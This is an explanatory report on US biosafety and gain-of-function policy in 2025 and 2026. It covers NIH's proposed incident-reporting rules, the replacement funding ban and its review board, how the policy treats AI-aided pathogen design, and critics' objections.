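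In August 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed new biosafety rules for the institutions it funds. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would replace nearly 50-year-old guidelines that cover only work with engineered genetic material, and would apply to all biohazards, including natural pathogens. This would close a significant gap, since a natural virus can escape as easily as an engineered one.

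Under proposed rules, institutions would have to report to NIH any suspected laboratory infection, any release that might endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest containment levels, even if it only might have exposed someone (NIH, 2026). They would deal with lesser incidents themselves. Institutions would have to post every report on a public website, whereas outsiders now have to request reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Publication would help laboratories learn from one another's mistakes, though fear of embarrassment could make some staff slower to report. NIH took comments until 19 October, and the rules remain a proposal.

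### American policy on gain-of-function research

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. An earlier policy on such research was about to take effect, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already made plans to comply with it. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed the order's deadline for a replacement policy.

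The replacement policy (United States Government, 2026) came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have one of seven results, which include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project might have such a result but isn't likely to, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

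Earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, whereas this one applies to any pathogen. This covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it leaves much more to judgment. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

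The policy is not yet fully in force. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, although another passage in the policy allows them until mid-January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says suspended projects must wait for both the board and the guidance. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance by early December, so those projects are probably still on hold.

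Under the policy, scientists may use AI software to design a new pathogen, unless the work involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern. The rules apply once they propose to make the pathogen. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the same administration is promoting AI to speed up science, with biotechnology among its priorities.

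The ban would have done little to prevent the SARS infections or the Pirbright leak, because both involved existing viruses that nobody was trying to enhance. It is better suited to preventing the rarer accident in which an enhanced virus escapes and causes a pandemic. The ban covers only federally funded work, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop such research nationwide. An AI company's classifier can hinder this research in a privately funded laboratory, but only if the scientists there use that company's model.
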